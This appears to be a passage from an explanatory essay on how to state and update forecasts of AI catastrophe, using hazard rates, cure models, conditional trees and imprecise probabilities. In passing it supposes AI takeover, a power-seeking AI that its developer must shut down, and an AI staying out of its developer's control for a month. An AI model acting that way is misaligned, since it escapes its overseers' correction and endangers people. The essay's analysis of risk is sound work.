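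Uncertainty about when the dangerous period will begin spreads the estimated risk over many years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* notes that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. It argues that because experts persistently disagree, people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Someone who does that may give every year a low hazard rate even if they expect the danger to be short and severe once it starts.

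The hazard rate can also fall without the world getting any safer. Suppose there is an even chance that AI carries a constant risk of 2 percent a year and an even chance that it carries none. The hazard rate starts at 1 percent. Fifty years without a disaster are less likely in the dangerous case, so after that time the probability of that case should drop to about 27 percent. The hazard rate is then about 0.5 percent, although the annual risk in each case is the same as before. AIRO's rate for the years after 2050 likewise applies only if no such catastrophe has happened by then.

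### When there is no median year

Medical statisticians have a similar problem with patients who may never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain the standard answer, a "mixture cure model". It separates the question of whether an event will ever happen from the question of when. Let p be the chance that it ever happens, and F(t) the chance that it has happened by time t if it is going to happen at all. Then:

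P(by time t) = p × F(t)

F(t) approaches 100 percent over time, so the cumulative probability levels off at p. If p is below 50 percent, the cumulative probability never reaches 50 percent, so there is no median year. The table assumes that if the disaster is going to happen, the average wait is ten years and the risk is the same in each year until it does.

| Chance that disaster ever comes | Years until the cumulative chance reaches 50% |
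|---|---|
| 90% | 8 |
| 60% | 18 |
| 51% | 39 |
| 49% | never |
| 20% | never |

If a person's total probability of disaster falls from 51 to 49 percent, their view has barely changed, but their median date moves from 39 years away to never. The January 2026 news stories about a later date for the end of humanity would therefore make no sense for anyone who thinks people will probably survive. Such a person can still estimate when the disaster would happen if it did. In every row of the table, a disaster that does happen has an even chance of happening within seven years.

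The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about smaller disasters in this way. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, an even chance that it comes by 2035. Together, these give a 31 percent chance by 2035. The overall chance passes 50 percent sometime between 2035 and 2050, so it would be wrong to call 2035 the experts' median year without adding that this assumes a disaster happens.

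The total chance of disaster can stay below 50 percent only if the yearly risk also falls toward zero eventually. Any constant risk, however small, makes disaster almost certain if it lasts long enough. If AIRO's 0.14 percent a year continued after 2100, the cumulative chance would pass 50 percent around 2505.

### What quiet years show

Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that disaster ever comes, with the same average wait of ten years if it does. Ten years pass and nothing happens. A disaster that was on its way had about a 37 percent chance of holding off that long (e⁻¹), so the chance that one is still coming is:

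(0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 0.08

Your 20 percent should fall to about 8 percent. The effect is much smaller for someone who expected a longer wait.

| Quiet years | Average wait of 10 years | Average wait of 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% |
| 20 | 3% | 14% |
| 30 | 1% | 12% |

A year without a catastrophe is evidence of lower risk only to the extent that a catastrophe was likely that year. One such year should lower AIRO's forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 from 12.3 percent to 12.29 percent. If none has happened by 2050, the chance of one in the rest of the century should be 6.7 percent.

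As time passes without a disaster, the chance of one in the next year can rise even while the chance of one ever coming falls. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a tourist waiting for a bus at 11:30 at night. There is a 60 percent chance that the bus still runs, and if it does, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If it hasn't come by 11:55, the chance that it will come at all has fallen from 60 percent to 20, but the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10 percent to 20. They also describe a geneticist waiting for a call from his dean. As the hour went by, he grew more doubtful that the dean would call, but also more nervous about putting another bottle of fruit flies to sleep in case the phone interrupted him.

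Nobody knows of a date by which an AI disaster would have to happen, if it happens at all. Still, a person who thinks the danger starts with superintelligence, and that superintelligence is close, can say without contradiction that the past ten years were reassuring and that next year will be the most dangerous yet.

A short wait also can't show whether an event is late or will never happen. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues demonstrate this with a leukemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. The survival curve levels off over the full period, which suggests that some patients are cured, but it is still falling when the data are cut off at one year. They also cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials in which early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in a direction nobody could predict. Extinction forecasts face a further difficulty because humanity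 is a single case, while those trials had many patients.

Another objection, in the case of extinction, is that survival can't count as evidence because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Thomas rejects this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He argues that what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. A past without extinction should therefore make us think that such events are rare. On this view, the calculation for quiet years works for extinction as it does for smaller disasters.

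The same reasoning applies when a scenario's date passes. Suppose a reader gives takeover a 20 percent chance overall, including 2 percentage points for the race ending of *AI 2027*, set in 2030. If 2031 arrives without a takeover and the reader learns nothing else, the estimate falls to 18 ÷ 98, or 18.4 percent. It falls further if the original 20 percent included other routes to takeover that had to happen by then.

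If no takeover has happened, how much a reader should lower their estimate of the risk depends on why. If nobody has built superintelligence by 2031, the reader has learned mainly that AI progressed more slowly than the scenario described. Three years of running superintelligence without a disaster would be much stronger evidence against takeover. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date for its prediction, so years without a disaster count against it only after somebody builds superintelligence.

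A forecaster might give a disaster a 20 percent chance of ever happening, with an average wait of ten years if it does. If ten years pass without the disaster, the forecaster needs a reason to still say 20 percent. Perhaps new evidence has made AI look more dangerous, or the dangerous period started later than the forecaster expected.

### Forecasts with an "if"

The expert panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress are conditional on how fast AI improves, but forecasts can also be conditional on policy. In the MIT and Queensland survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed risks over the next five years, both under business as usual and with practical safety measures in place. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of an outcome that met the survey's broad definition of catastrophic.

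Separating the assumption from the forecast shows where people disagree. Two forecasters might both put the risk of an AI disaster at 5 percent with strict rules and 20 percent without them. If one thinks strict rules are 90 percent likely and the other thinks they are 10 percent likely, their overall figures will be 6.5 and 18.5 percent. The difference comes entirely from their disagreement about whether governments will adopt strict rules.

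Conditional forecasts can't by themselves show what a policy would achieve, because governments may adopt strict rules mostly after AI has done something frightening. The condition also has to be exact. The panel's question about governments restricting AI covered only a system's initial release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute said this didn't count because the models had already been released.

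### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. Suppose an engineer says a bridge has a 20 percent chance of collapsing this winter, so the town repairs it and it stands. A scoring rule would count the 20 percent as an error, even though the engineer was not wrong. Some forecasters already allow for this with AI. In a 2023 project run by Rosenberg and colleagues, three of the participants worried about AI risk lowered their estimates because the risk was getting more attention.

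A forecaster who wants a single overall figure has to allow for its effect on readers. Suppose the risk is 20 percent if nobody warns of it, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers it by half a point. A forecast of 20 percent would cut the risk to 10 percent, and a forecast of 10 percent would cut it to 15. Only a forecast of about 13.3 percent would match the risk that remained after it was published. That would be a strange number to publish, because it is neither the risk if people do nothing nor the risk if they do as much as possible.

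Forecasts are clearer when they give both the risk if nothing changes and the risk if people respond. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes basing regulation on forecasts of the first kind. AI models run by an outside agency would read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would forecast the chance of specific dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, over the next 1 to 12 months if the developer's research went ahead as planned. A high enough forecast would trigger regulation.

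These forecasts are hard to check. If a high forecast leads regulators to stop the research, nobody finds out what would have happened, so only low forecasts can be scored. This also gives any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen an excuse to say that the warning worked. That claim is credible only if the forecaster said beforehand which response would lower the risk, and by how much.

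### Trees of nearer questions

A forecast for 2100 is more useful if it includes earlier events that would change it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, then for events, typically by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change that estimate a lot. A conditional tree records the chance of each event and the revised estimate of extinction risk if it happens.

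Here is an invented tree for someone who starts at 3 percent, the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament. The first event is that, by 2030, a developer has to shut down a power-seeking AI. The second is that, by 2050, AI causes large-scale deaths and governments respond badly. For simplicity, the second can happen only if the first does.

| What happens | Chance | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
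| Neither event | 90% | 2% |
| Only the first | 7.5% | 6% |
| Both | 2.5% | 30% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 3 percent, as it must. In 2030 this person will know whether the first event has happened, and should then change their estimate to either 2 or 12 percent. Others can check whether they do, but nobody can check the 30 percent. A tree can therefore test whether people revise their estimates as they said they would and how well they predict the nearer events, but not how well they predict the last step to extinction.

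McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters estimate how much each answer would change their view. They compared 13 of the questions with 10 popular ones about AI from forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

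Even the best question, on large-scale deaths and a failed response by 2050, would resolve only about 6 percent of the uncertainty about extinction. A popular question on when machines will match human intelligence would resolve 0.14 percent. There were only eight superforecasters, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. The large gap between the two sets of questions is probably real, but the exact scores could easily change with a bigger group.

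The interviews also suggested that experts found questions about both alignment and actual harm informative, while superforecasters cared mainly about actual harm. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the experts without changing the superforecasters' views.

### One number or a range

Some researchers think a single probability is the wrong tool for a question with so little evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) explains why with a six-sided die. If you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, then at least one and at most four of the six sides have a star. The probability of rolling a star is therefore between 17 and 67 percent. Lohn calls the lower figure the "belief" in a star and the upper figure its "plausibility". The gap between them comes from ignorance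 about the three unseen sides. Such a range is called an imprecise probability.

A single probability hides how much is unknown. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one of them has a star. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 33 percent, based only on the sides you have seen, or at 42 percent, by assuming that each unseen side has an even chance of having one. A listener who hears only one of these numbers can't tell that half the die is unknown.

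Lohn applies this to the worried and skeptical groups of 2023, whose starting medians were 25 percent and 0.1 percent. Both groups could have seen the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe, 0.05 percent on his scale. The skeptics would reach their low figure if they also saw a lot of evidence against it (about 50 percent), and the worried group would reach its high figure if it saw almost none (0.15 percent). They would then be disagreeing about the evidence against catastrophe. Asking both groups how strong they thought the evidence was on each side would have settled whether this was so, but nobody did. Lohn wants officials to ask experts about the strength of the evidence for and against a disaster, as well as its likelihood.

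Ranges have their own problems, including how to combine them. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent confident in catastrophe. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32 percent. If they assign it to confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4 percent. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming, and accepts that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

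A range may also fail to settle a decision. If a treaty is worth signing only when the risk is above 3 percent, officials can't tell from a range of 1 to 10 percent whether to sign it. They could plan for the worst figure in the range, but then their decision would depend on the 10 percent, which may be the least carefully chosen number.

Someone who says "anything is possible" and literally means a range of 0 to 100 percent can't learn from experience. In the earlier example of a disaster with an average wait of ten years, suppose the chance that it ever comes is between 5 and 50 percent. Ten quiet years lower that range to about 2 to 27 percent. A range of 0 to 100 percent would stay the same, because its endpoints represent certainty, and no number of quiet years can change the mind of someone who is already certain.

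These are good reasons to keep the single number, which people need for decisions and scoring. The speaker can still give a range with it, as long as they say whether the range covers other people's opinions or their own doubt.

### A p(doom) rewritten

Suppose someone says, "My p(doom) is 10 percent." With invented figures, a fuller version could read:

> "I think there is a 10 percent chance that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 by the end of 2050, and a 1 percent chance that this happens by the end of 2030. These estimates include an even chance that by 2030 the United States and China will both require outside safety tests before a company trains a more powerful model. My 2050 estimate would be 6 percent with that rule and 14 percent without it. It is mostly judgment, and well-informed people I have argued with say anything from 0.5 to 40 percent. I would change my estimate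 most if an AI stayed out of its developer's control for a month or more before 2031, which I think is 20 percent likely. I will go up to 30 percent if that happens and down to 5 percent if it doesn't."
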